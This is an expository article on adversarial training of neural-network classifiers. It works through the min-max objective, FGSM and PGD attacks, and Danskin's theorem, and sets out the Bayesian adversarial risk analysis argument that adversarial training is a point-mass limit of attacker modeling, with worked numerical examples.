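# Adversarial training as a limiting case of Bayesian attacker modeling

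## Adversarial training and the Bayesian ideas needed to analyze it

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model, usually a neural network that classifies images, harder to fool. During training, the developer looks for the small change to each input that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to get the altered input right. The method took shape in the mid-2010s and is still the best-known defense of its kind. Some statisticians have since proposed a broader approach that includes it, in which the defender holds a probability distribution over what an attacker might do. In their account, adversarial training is the limiting case in which that distribution shrinks to a single attack.

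### From ordinary training to the min-max objective

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. How it does so depends on its parameters $\theta$, which in a neural network may be millions of numbers. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ scores the output against the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over $N$ labeled examples:

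$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

A network trained this way can do very well on fresh data of the same kind and still fail on inputs that hardly differ from it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) describe a typical case, in which a fairly simple network correctly labels 99% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of such images. An attack that takes little computation reduces its accuracy to 62%, and the network labels one altered image as a 7 even though it still looks like a 2 to a person.

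"Slightly" is usually defined by a perturbation ball, the set of changes the attacker may make. It normally contains every change $\delta$ whose size is at most $\varepsilon$ in a chosen norm. In the maximum norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. A common setting is $\varepsilon = 8$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. The ball roughly approximates the set of changes that leave the picture looking the same, and few people in the field would claim it does more than that.

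Adversarial training swaps the loss at each training input for the largest loss anywhere in the ball around it:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max objective central to the subject and traced formulas of this type to Abraham Wald's statistical work of the 1930s and 1940s. The attacker's problem is the inner maximization, and the defender's is the outer minimization. The objective is appealing because of the guarantee it offers. If the largest loss in the ball around an input is small, no attacker can fool the model with a change inside that ball, whatever method they use.

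### One round of training

The inner maximum has no formula for a neural network, so the developer has to search for it. Earlier researchers had already trained on adversarial examples, but their search was too slow to be practical. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut it to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

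The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each pixel. If the loss were linear in the input across the whole ball, the strongest attack would shift every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, which is the perturbation the formula gives.

For logistic regression, one step reaches the maximum. With weights $w$, an intercept $b$ and labels $y = \pm 1$, the loss depends on the input only through $y(w^\top x + b)$, and the attacker can lower that number by at most $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. So the largest loss is $\log\big(1 + \exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b))\big)$. (The formula printed in the paper also multiplies the $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ term by $y$, which is right only for $y = +1$.) For a logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error from 1.6% to 99%, with $\varepsilon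 = 0.25$ on pixels running from 0 to 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a neural network on an equal mix of its loss on clean digits and its loss on attacked digits. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on digits with random changes of the same maximum size, and the error rate on attacked digits stayed at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. The effects of random pixel changes on the loss mostly cancel out, so noise rarely produces the inputs that cause errors.

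Deep networks are not straight-line functions, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more bending along the one-step attack direction than along random directions, which is awkward for a method that assumes no bending at all. Mądry and colleagues therefore used many small steps, an attack known as projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

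Each step moves the current input a distance $\alpha$ in a direction that increases the loss, then applies the projection $\Pi$, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. For the maximum norm, the projection clips any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. On CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the attack took seven steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$, starting from a random point in the ball.

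Once the search stops at some $x'$, the developer treats it as an ordinary training input and updates the parameters with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x', y).$$

That completes one round, which in practice uses a batch of examples at once. The parameters have changed, so the old $x'$ may no longer be damaging, and the next round repeats the search.

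Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy depends greatly on which attack is used, as the CIFAR10 results of Mądry and colleagues for their larger network show.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, one-step attack | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
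|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on one-step attacks was very accurate against one-step attacks, even more so than on clean images, but had no resistance to PGD because it had overfitted to the narrow set of inputs that the one-step formula produces. PGD training gave real resistance but lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. On the easier MNIST digits, PGD training reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack the researchers tried.

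### Why the gradient at the maximizer suffices, and when it does not

The parameter update holds $x'$ fixed, although the worst $\delta$ changes with $\theta$. The defender wants to reduce the largest loss, $\phi(\theta) = \max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, and computing its gradient seems to require differentiating through the attack as well.

Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, removes the need. Suppose that the ball is closed and bounded, that the loss has a continuous gradient in $\theta$, and that exactly one $\delta^*$ attains the maximum. Then

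$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y).$$

Roughly, a small change in $\theta$ shifts the worst perturbation, but so close to a maximum this shift barely changes the loss, leaving only the direct effect of $\theta$. The developer can therefore find the worst input, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary gradient with respect to $\theta$.

The condition that there be exactly one maximizer matters because, when several perturbations tie for the maximum, lowering the loss at one of them may raise it at another. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that the gradient at any maximizer, if nonzero, gives a direction that lowers the largest loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed by counterexample that this is false. Cevher gives a simpler counterexample in a seminar talk, *Adversarial training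 should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be $\theta\delta$, with $\delta$ ranging from $-1$ to $1$. The largest loss is then $|\theta|$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$. But at $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ ties for the maximum. If we pick $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1, so a descent step of any size moves $\theta$ below zero and increases $|\theta|$.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Cevher shows that searches from different starting points in real networks end at distinct perturbations with similar losses, so at least near-ties are common. The corrected update that Latorre and colleagues derived improved robustness faster early in training on CIFAR10. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with standard modern components, and they concede that current theory cannot explain why.

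Another gap arises because PGD stops at a local maximum, which need not be the largest loss in the ball. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a search that ends well short of the true maximum can yield a misleading parameter update. Stopping short also affects measurements of robustness. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that any particular attack can only underestimate the true worst-case loss, so training may produce a model whose weaknesses remain but are hard to find. Using stronger attacks, they cut the robust accuracy of one published CIFAR10 defense from 75% to below 10%. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, they report only that robust accuracy is below 47%, the figure they started from.

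The evidence for trusting PGD anyway is mostly experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate local maxima with nearly equal losses and no extreme outliers. They acknowledge that this does not rule out an isolated point with much higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, but that the trained models do seem robust, at least to the kind of perturbation they trained on. In practice, then, developers train against PGD, which only approximates the ideal min-max objective.

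### The Bayesian vocabulary

Both kinds of training described so far end with one value of $\theta$. Bayesian statistics instead keeps a probability distribution over $\theta$ and revises it in the light of data. In the terms that Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out for practitioners, the prior $p(\theta)$ expresses belief about the parameters before any data. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the labels actually observed in the data $\mathcal{D}$. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the revised belief:

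$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

A logistic regression with a single input number has only two parameters, a weight $w$ and an intercept $b$, and can serve as an example. The model gives label $+1$ the probability $\sigma(wx + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Let the prior for $w$ and for $b$ be independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the data be just two points: $x = 1$ with label $+1$, and $x = -1$ with label $-1$. The likelihood works out as $\sigma(w+b)\,\sigma(w-b)$, so

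$$p(w, b \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \sigma(w+b)\,\sigma(w-b)\, e^{-(w^2+b^2)/2}.$$

A weight of 5 would fit both points almost perfectly but is very improbable under the prior. The prior density is highest at a weight of 0, where the model gives both labels equal probability. The posterior density peaks between these weights, at $w \approx 0.675$ and $b = 0$. These parameter values are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

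Cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood of one label, so the negative log-posterior is the total training loss plus a term from the prior, here $(w^2+b^2)/2$, and a constant. The MAP estimate therefore minimizes the usual loss plus a penalty on large parameters. Machine-learning practitioners had long used this penalty, called weight decay, and *Encoding the latent posterior of Bayesian Neural Networks for uncertainty quantification* (2020) spells out the correspondence for Gaussian priors. With a flat prior, the penalty disappears and finding the MAP estimate is the same as ordinary training.

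Using only the MAP estimate treats the posterior as a point mass, a probability distribution that puts all its probability on one value. Averaging a function over a point mass returns the function's value at that point. This approximation loses accuracy when there is little data. At a new input $x = 2$, the MAP estimate gives label $+1$ a probability of about 0.79. Averaging the prediction over the whole posterior gives about 0.71, because two data points leave many other pairs of $w$ and $b$ plausible, and some of them make the other label more likely.

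A Bayesian neural network does the same with all the parameters of a network, predicting with

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta.$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for deep networks, as *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes, so practitioners approximate it, for instance by averaging predictions over parameter settings drawn from an approximate posterior.

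### The question about the attacker

A defender is uncertain about the parameters and also about which altered input will arrive. The min-max objective handles the second uncertainty by using only the most damaging input in the ball. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, describe the standard setup as a two-player zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Rios Insua and colleagues start from the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They use adversarial risk analysis, a Bayesian method in which the defender forecasts the attacker's choice based on her uncertainty about his aims and beliefs.

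Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), from the same school, claim in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* that adversarial training is the limiting case of Bayesian attacker modeling with a point mass for the attack and a point estimate for the parameters. The same formula can also be interpreted as distributionally robust optimization, which takes the worst case over a set of probability distributions. The two interpretations differ in the assumption about the attacker that the inner maximum represents.

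## The Bayesian view: adversarial training assumes a known attacker

The claim that adversarial training is a limiting case of Bayesian attacker modeling comes from statisticians including David Ríos Insua, Roi Naveiro, Víctor Gallego and Pablo Arce, several of them at the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Madrid. They object to the game theory behind the min-max objective. In their view, a defender who trains only on the worst perturbation acts as if she knew what the attacker wants, what he knows about her model and how much he can change. In most security problems, she knows little of this for certain.

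### Forecasting an opponent

The statisticians' alternative, adversarial risk analysis (ARA), dates from 2009 and builds on Bayesian treatments of games from the early 1980s. Rios Insua and colleagues explain it with a two-move game. The defender chooses a defense $d$, such as the parameters of a classifier. The attacker sees $d$ and then chooses an attack $a$. Each player has a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much that player likes them, and assigns probabilities to those outcomes given $d$ and $a$. Weighting the utilities by the probabilities gives the expected utilities, $\psi_D(d,a)$ for the defender and $\psi_A(d,a)$ for the attacker.

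Standard game theory solves the game backwards:

$$a^*(d) = \arg\max_a \psi_A(d,a), \qquad d^* = \arg\max_d \psi_D\big(d, a^*(d)\big).$$

The attacker picks his best reply to each defense, and the defender picks the defense that does best against that reply. He needs no insight into her thinking, because he has seen her move. She, however, cannot compute $a^*(d)$ without his utility function and his probabilities. The statisticians call the assumption that she has them common knowledge. (Game theorists usually mean something stronger by the term, namely that each player also knows what the other knows, and so on without end.)

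ARA drops the assumption. The defender puts a probability distribution $F$ on the attacker's utility function and probabilities. Each draw from $F$ describes one attacker she might face, and each of these attackers has a best attack. From her side his expected utility is therefore a random quantity, $\Psi_A(d,a)$, and her forecast is the probability that a given attack comes out best:

$$p_D(a \mid d) = \Pr_F\Big[a = \arg\max_{a'} \Psi_A(d,a')\Big].$$

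In practice she estimates this by simulation. She draws an attacker from $F$, solves his problem, records the attack he would choose, and repeats. Then she takes the defense with the highest expected utility under the forecast:

$$d^*_{\text{ARA}} = \arg\max_d \int \psi_D(d,a)\, p_D(a \mid d)\, da.$$

*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* applies the same method outside machine learning. It treats the attacker's decision as a chance event in the defender's problem and supports only the defender, whose solution need not be an equilibrium of the game.

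An invented example shows how much the forecast can matter. A company must choose between two spam filters, and a spammer can send his message plain or disguise it. The keyword filter lets through 20% of plain spam and 60% of disguised spam. The sender filter, which mostly ignores the text, lets through 40% of plain spam and 50% of disguised spam. The spammer knows these rates and values a delivered message at 1, but disguising a message costs him $c$. The company does not know $c$ and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

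A disguise raises the spammer's chance of delivery by 0.4 against the keyword filter, so he uses one if $c$ is below 0.4, which has probability 0.4. A disguise raises his chance by only 0.1 against the sender filter, so he uses one with probability 0.1. The defender therefore expects the keyword filter to let through $0.4 \times 60\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 36\%$ of spam and the sender filter $0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 40\% = 41\%$, so she installs the keyword filter. If she had looked only at the worst message for each filter, she would have compared 60% with 50% and installed the sender filter.

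### What she has to guess about him

*Adversarial classification* (2018) brought ARA to classifiers with two classes, and Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, extended it to any number. They divide the labels into bad ones, such as several kinds of fraud, and good ones. The attacker holds a bad object with features $x$ and label $y$, and he gains only if the classifier gives it a good label. If he alters the features to $z$, his expected utility is

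$$\sum_{c\ \text{good}} u_c\, p_c(z),$$

where $u_c$ is his gain when the classifier answers $c$, and $p_c(z)$ is the probability he gives to that answer. The defender replaces both with random quantities, $U_c$ and $P_c$, and gets a random best attack:

$$X'(x,y) = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{c\ \text{good}} U_c\, P_c(z), \qquad p(x' \mid x, y) = \Pr\big[X'(x,y) = x'\big].$$

The last expression is an attack distribution, a probability distribution over the altered inputs that the attacker may produce.

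The attacker's gains are fairly easy to model. The defender can scale them to lie between 0 and 1 and draw them from a beta distribution, which is flexible on that range. If she thinks he prefers one outcome to another, she discards the draws that contradict this. His beliefs about her classifier are harder to model. Gallego and colleagues suggest that she list the inputs from which $z$ could plausibly have come, average her own classifier's probabilities over them, and draw his belief from a beta distribution around that average. She chooses the variance to express how unsure she is of his knowledge.

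If the attacker cannot see the defense, he has to guess it, so the defender's model of him contains his model of her, which may contain another model of him. Rios Insua and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no more information, and put an uninformative distribution there. This is more practical than principled, but any defender who reasons about an opponent's reasoning has to stop at some level.

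### How the forecast becomes a single worst attack

Adversarial training follows from ARA when the defender is certain about the attacker. Let her defense be the parameters $\theta$, let the attack be a perturbation $\delta$ of an input $x$ with label $y$, and let her utility be minus the loss, $-L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. Suppose $F$ is a point mass on a single attacker whose utility is the opposite of hers, $+L$. He knows $\theta$ and the correct label, so he can compute the loss of any perturbation exactly. He can use any perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$, but none larger.

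Nothing about this attacker is random, so neither is his best attack. The forecast $p_D(\delta \mid \theta)$ puts all its probability on

$$\delta^*(\theta) = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The integral over attacks reduces to its value at that one point, and the defender's expected utility becomes

$$-L\big(\theta, x+\delta^*(\theta), y\big) = -\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

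If several perturbations tie for the maximum, the defender cannot tell which one the attacker will choose, but they all give her the same loss. Averaging over the training examples and maximizing over $\theta$ then gives the min-max objective. The spam example reduces to the worst case in the same way. If the defender is sure that a disguise costs the spammer nothing, he always uses one, and she compares 60% with 50%, as the worst-case defender does.

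Rios Insua and colleagues write adversarial training as this kind of two-move game, with the attacker's loss equal to minus the defender's. Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego (2020), in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, call it a zero-sum game and note that researchers usually make this choice. This makes the min-max attacker alter every input, whatever its label, whereas a real spammer leaves other people's legitimate mail alone.

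### Proposition 3, line by line

Arce and colleagues derive the same objective from the likelihood, without utilities. They call their attack distribution, $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$, the adversarial channel. It may depend on $\theta$ because the attacker may have access to the model. The defender can specify it directly, for instance as a standard attack with added noise, rather than derive it from the attacker's aims. In Proposition 3, they describe adversarial training as a "deterministic, point-estimate limit" of a defense that operates during training.

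That defense starts from a deliberately fictitious account of the training data. The training inputs are clean, but the model supposes that each input $x_i$ has a hidden attacked version $x_i'$ and that the label $y_i$ depends on this version. Parameters can then explain the labels well only if they classify attacked inputs correctly. (Arce and colleagues also describe a defense for use after deployment, which keeps the more natural assumption that the label depends on the clean input and tries to infer that input from the altered one.) Since nobody observes $x_i'$, the likelihood of each label is an average over attacks. If the prior for $\theta$ is independent of the prior for the parameters that describe the inputs, the log-posterior for $\theta$ is, up to a constant,

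$$\log p(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{x_i' \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i, \theta)}\big[p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta)\big].$$

The proof begins with this line. It is still fully Bayesian, and the defender does not have to model how clean inputs arise.

Next come two definitions. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$, and $x_i^*$ is the input in the perturbation ball around $x_i$ with the largest loss. Arce and colleagues then make the attack distribution a point mass at $x_i^*$. (The worst input depends on the label, although their notation for the channel leaves the label out.) The average over attacks becomes a single term:

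$$\log p(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i^*, \theta).$$

Suppose the attacker can alter a training example in two ways, and the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 under one attack and 0.2 under the other. If both attacks are equally likely, the averaged likelihood is 0.55 and the example adds about 0.60 to the loss. With a point mass on the worse attack, the likelihood is 0.2, the example adds about 1.61, and the model's performance on the other attack no longer affects the loss.

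The third step replaces the posterior with the MAP estimate, which minimizes the loss on the worst inputs plus the usual penalty from the prior:

$$\theta_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_\theta \left( \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i^*, y_i) - \log p(\theta) \right).$$

Arce and colleagues then take a flat prior, which removes the penalty. (Over unbounded parameters such a prior is improper, meaning that it has no finite total to scale to 1.) By definition, the loss at $x_i^*$ is the largest in the ball, so the last line is

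$$\theta_{\text{AT}} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{z \in B(x_i, \varepsilon)} L(\theta, z, y_i),$$

where $B(x_i,\varepsilon)$ is the ball. Apart from a factor of $1/N$, which does not change the minimizer, this is the min-max objective.

| Step in the proof | Assumption it fixes | What the defender could keep instead |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood averaged over attacks | Labels depend on attacked inputs, and the defender can specify how attacks arise | This is the general model |
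| Loss equal to the negative log-likelihood | Her losses are those of cross-entropy or its equivalent for another likelihood | Utilities that weigh some errors more heavily, as in ARA |
| Point mass at the worst input | The attacker wants the highest loss, knows $\theta$ and the label, has budget $\varepsilon$ and always finds the maximum | A spread of aims, knowledge, budgets and methods |
| MAP estimate | One parameter setting can represent the posterior | Predictions averaged over the posterior |
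| Flat prior | No parameter values are more plausible than others before the data | A normal prior, which adds weight decay |

The point-mass step contains all the assumptions about the attacker. ARA helps analyze that step because it models the attacker's aims, beliefs and options separately, so the defender can doubt one without doubting the others. The MAP estimate and the flat prior concern her uncertainty about her own model, and she can keep or relax them regardless of what she thinks of the attacker. If she drops only the point mass, she trains a single network against a distribution of attacks. This is nearly the same as averaged training, which minimizes the expected loss under an attack distribution, except that here the logarithm is outside the average.

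Arce and colleagues add that a different prior recovers another known defense, adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes a network for giving different outputs on clean and attacked versions of an input. This prior is unusual because it depends on the training inputs.

### Why they would relax the assumptions

Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues introduced the common-knowledge assumption in 2004 with the field's first game-theoretic model. Rios Insua and colleagues describe the model in three stages. First, the defender trains a classifier as if nobody would attack it. Then the attacker, who knows everything about the classifier, finds the lowest-cost changes that get a malicious item accepted. Finally, the defender, who knows the attacker's costs, computes his best attack for every possible item and adjusts her decisions to match. Her probability $p(x' \mid x, y)$ is 1 for the attack she has computed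 and 0 for any other, so the model already contains a point mass like the one in Proposition 3. Dalvi and colleagues themselves stressed that common knowledge was a strong assumption.

The Madrid group's main objection is that people in a security conflict hide information from each other. A fraudster does not publish what he earns from each kind of fraud or what he has learned about the bank's software. In the journal version of their paper, Gallego and colleagues (2024) extend the point to business competition and remark that other researchers rely on common knowledge "perhaps implicitly". Adversarial training fits that description well, since its formula has no term for the attacker's utility. Game theory can represent private information through the games of incomplete information that John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, in which each player has a type that the other cannot see. But the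 players must still share one prior over the types, and Rios Insua and colleagues find this no more realistic than common knowledge when the players are enemies.

Rios Insua and colleagues also doubt that attackers know the model. The inner maximization needs gradients, so the attacker must have the network's architecture and weights. They write that such complete knowledge is "almost never the case", except perhaps for insiders, but they grant that an attacker who moves second has time to probe the system and learn about it. I think this is a large concession when the model stays unchanged after release. It makes full knowledge the least implausible of the three certainties, though it doesn't support the other two.

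The assumption about the attacker's aims is weaker. Gallego and colleagues test an ordinary classifier that uses 76 yes-or-no features to label programs as trojans, adware, viruses or harmless software. Its accuracy is 69% on unaltered programs and falls to 53%, 51%, 45% and 42% when the attacker may change one, two, three or four features. Such an attacker wants his malware to pass as harmless, so his interests conflict with the defender's, but they are not exactly opposite. He gains nothing if the classifier mistakes a trojan for a virus, but the defender may care because the two call for different countermeasures.

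Rios Insua and colleagues warn that norm balls, the usual choice of attack budget, may not resemble real attacks. Their example is a printed circular sticker, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues in 2017, that fools image classifiers when someone places it in the scene. The sticker completely changes a small part of the picture, so it falls far outside a ball that lets each pixel change by at most 3%. But a developer can maximize the loss over some other set, such as all placements of a sticker, so the objection counts more against the usual choice of ball than against taking a maximum.

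Fixing the attacker's preferences at a single guess can also make the defender's choice unstable, as Rios Insua and colleagues note, drawing on work by Tahir Ekin and others. In the spam example, a defender who is certain that a disguise costs the spammer 0.39 expects him to use one against the keyword filter, so she installs the sender filter. If she is certain that it costs 0.41, she expects plain spam and installs the keyword filter. If she instead uses a distribution over the cost $c$, shifting it by 0.02 barely changes her expected losses.

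Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, had already described standard defenses as minimizing a "point estimate" of the worst-case loss. They were concerned that a model's robustness may deteriorate sharply against attackers who exceed the limits fixed in advance. Arce and colleagues likewise argue that training on a distribution of attacks can protect a model against kinds of attack absent from its training, and they report supporting experiments.

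All of these arguments depend on reading the inner maximum as a forecast of what the attacker will do. A defender who uses it only as a precaution makes no such forecast, though she still has to choose the perturbation ball. The Bayesian defender has to specify a distribution over the attacker's aims and beliefs, often with little evidence, and spend compute on simulations. In the version of ARA that works after deployment, she simulates attacks on plausible originals until enough of the results resemble the input she received. Very few do when the inputs are high-dimensional, as images are, so Gallego and colleagues moved the simulated attacks into the training phase for large problems.

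## Methods that train against a distribution of attacks

A Bayesian defense takes far less computation during training than after deployment. On MNIST, the training-phase defense of Arce and colleagues takes 4.69 milliseconds per batch, compared with 2.48 for ordinary training. Their defense for use after deployment takes 2,470 milliseconds to classify one image, compared with 1.60 for an undefended network. Five published training algorithms repeatedly draw attacked inputs from a distribution and adjust the network to them. They differ in where the distribution comes from and how they combine the losses at different attacks.

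### One input, two attacks, four losses

Suppose an attacker can alter an input in two ways, one weak and one strong, and the defender considers both equally likely. The network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 under the weak attack and 0.1 under the strong one, so the cross-entropy losses are $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$ and $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$. The defender can combine these losses into one number in at least four ways.

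| Training objective | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian likelihood | $-\log(0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1)$ | 0.69 |
| Average loss | $0.5 \times 0.11 + 0.5 \times 2.30$ | 1.20 |
| Average loss, with each attack weighted by exp(loss) | $0.1 \times 0.11 + 0.9 \times 2.30$ | 2.08 |
| Worst case | $\max(0.11,\, 2.30)$ | 2.30 |

The exact likelihood averages the two probabilities and then takes the logarithm, whereas the average loss takes the logarithms first. In the third row, exp(loss) is one divided by the probability of the correct label. The weights are therefore in the ratio of $1/0.9$ to $1/0.1$, so they are 0.1 and 0.9 when scaled to sum to 1.

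The exact Bayesian loss limits the penalty for failing badly against one attack. As the strong attack drives the correct label's probability toward zero, the other three losses grow without limit. The exact Bayesian loss can't exceed $-\log 0.45 \approx 0.80$, because the weak attack still has half the weight in the average.

Its gradient shows the same tolerance. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the correct label under the $k$-th of $K$ sampled attacks, and let $L_k = -\log p_k$. With the attacks held fixed,

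$$-\nabla_\theta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \nabla_\theta L_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j} p_j}.$$

The example gives the weak attack a weight of 0.9 and the strong attack 0.1, so most of the weight goes to the attack that the network already withstands. The third row of the table has these weights reversed.

This happens because the likelihood rests on a fictitious account of the data in which the label depends on a hidden attacked input, so the label is evidence about which attack took place. The network would probably have mislabeled the strongly attacked input, so a correct label suggests the other attack, and Bayes' theorem gives that weak attack a probability of 0.9. This is sound inference about a hidden cause, but an odd guide for a defender who wants to repair her network's weaknesses. Loss gradients tend to be larger where an attack succeeds,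 which offsets part of the imbalance, but the offset disappears when an attack succeeds almost completely. If the strong attack reduced the correct label's probability to 0.001, the attack's weight would also be about 0.001, and training would nearly ignore it.

### The Jensen bound

Arce and colleagues start from the exact likelihood but mostly train on the average loss, for computational reasons. They want a whole posterior over the network's parameters, and they approximate it by variational inference, which picks the closest match from a family of simpler distributions. Theirs, $q_\psi(\theta)$, treats every weight as an independent normal variable, and $\psi$ lists the means and variances. To fit it, they would like to maximize the evidence lower bound,

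$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q_\psi}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{x_i' \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i, \theta)}\big[p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta)\big]\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first part rewards parameters that fit the labels. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalizes $q_\psi$ according to how far it has moved from the prior.

The logarithm outside the inner average is a problem because developers normally estimate an average from a few random draws, and the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. In the two-attack example, a developer who draws one attack gets $-0.11$ half the time and $-2.30$ the other half, so her estimate averages $-1.20$, while the exact value is $-0.69$.

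Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[p(y \mid x', \theta)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\log p(y \mid x', \theta)\big].$$

Arce and colleagues replace the left side with the right side, which gives a lower bound on the objective they wanted to maximize. A few random draws can now estimate this bound without bias. The method is the same as averaged training, apart from the KL penalty and the average over parameters.

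They present the replacement as a way to make the problem tractable, but it can also change which network scores better. Suppose a second network is more even than the one in the example and gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 under both attacks. The uneven network has the lower loss under the exact likelihood, at 0.69 against 0.80. The even network has the lower average loss, at 0.80 against 1.20, and also the lower worst-case loss. A defender who worries about the strong attack would probably prefer the approximation to the exact Bayesian answer.

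One round of training on the bound works as follows.

1. Draw the network's parameters from $q_\psi$, by adding scaled random noise to the means.
2. For each input in the batch, draw an attacked version from the attack distribution, using the parameters just drawn.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked inputs, add the KL penalty, and move $\psi$ in the direction that lowers the total.

The developer can differentiate through the random draws by writing them as fixed functions of $\psi$ and independent noise. After training, the defender draws several sets of parameters from $q_\psi$ and averages their predictions, without needing to simulate attacks.

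An appendix gives a second procedure that targets the exact objective. It draws several attacks for each input and combines their gradients using the weights $w_k$ above. The estimate is still biased, but the bias vanishes as the number of draws grows. Like the exact likelihood, this procedure gives more weight to attacks that already fail.

### What the attack distribution looks like in practice

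The algorithm will work with any attack distribution that a developer can sample from. The simplest one that Arce and colleagues build from an actual attack takes one gradient step and adds noise:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2} + \zeta, \qquad \zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The step follows the gradient, scaled to a Euclidean length of $\varepsilon$, whereas the fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient's signs. The noise is added after this step, so the attacked input can end up outside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$. A multi-step version uses PGD and also adds its noise after the last projection.

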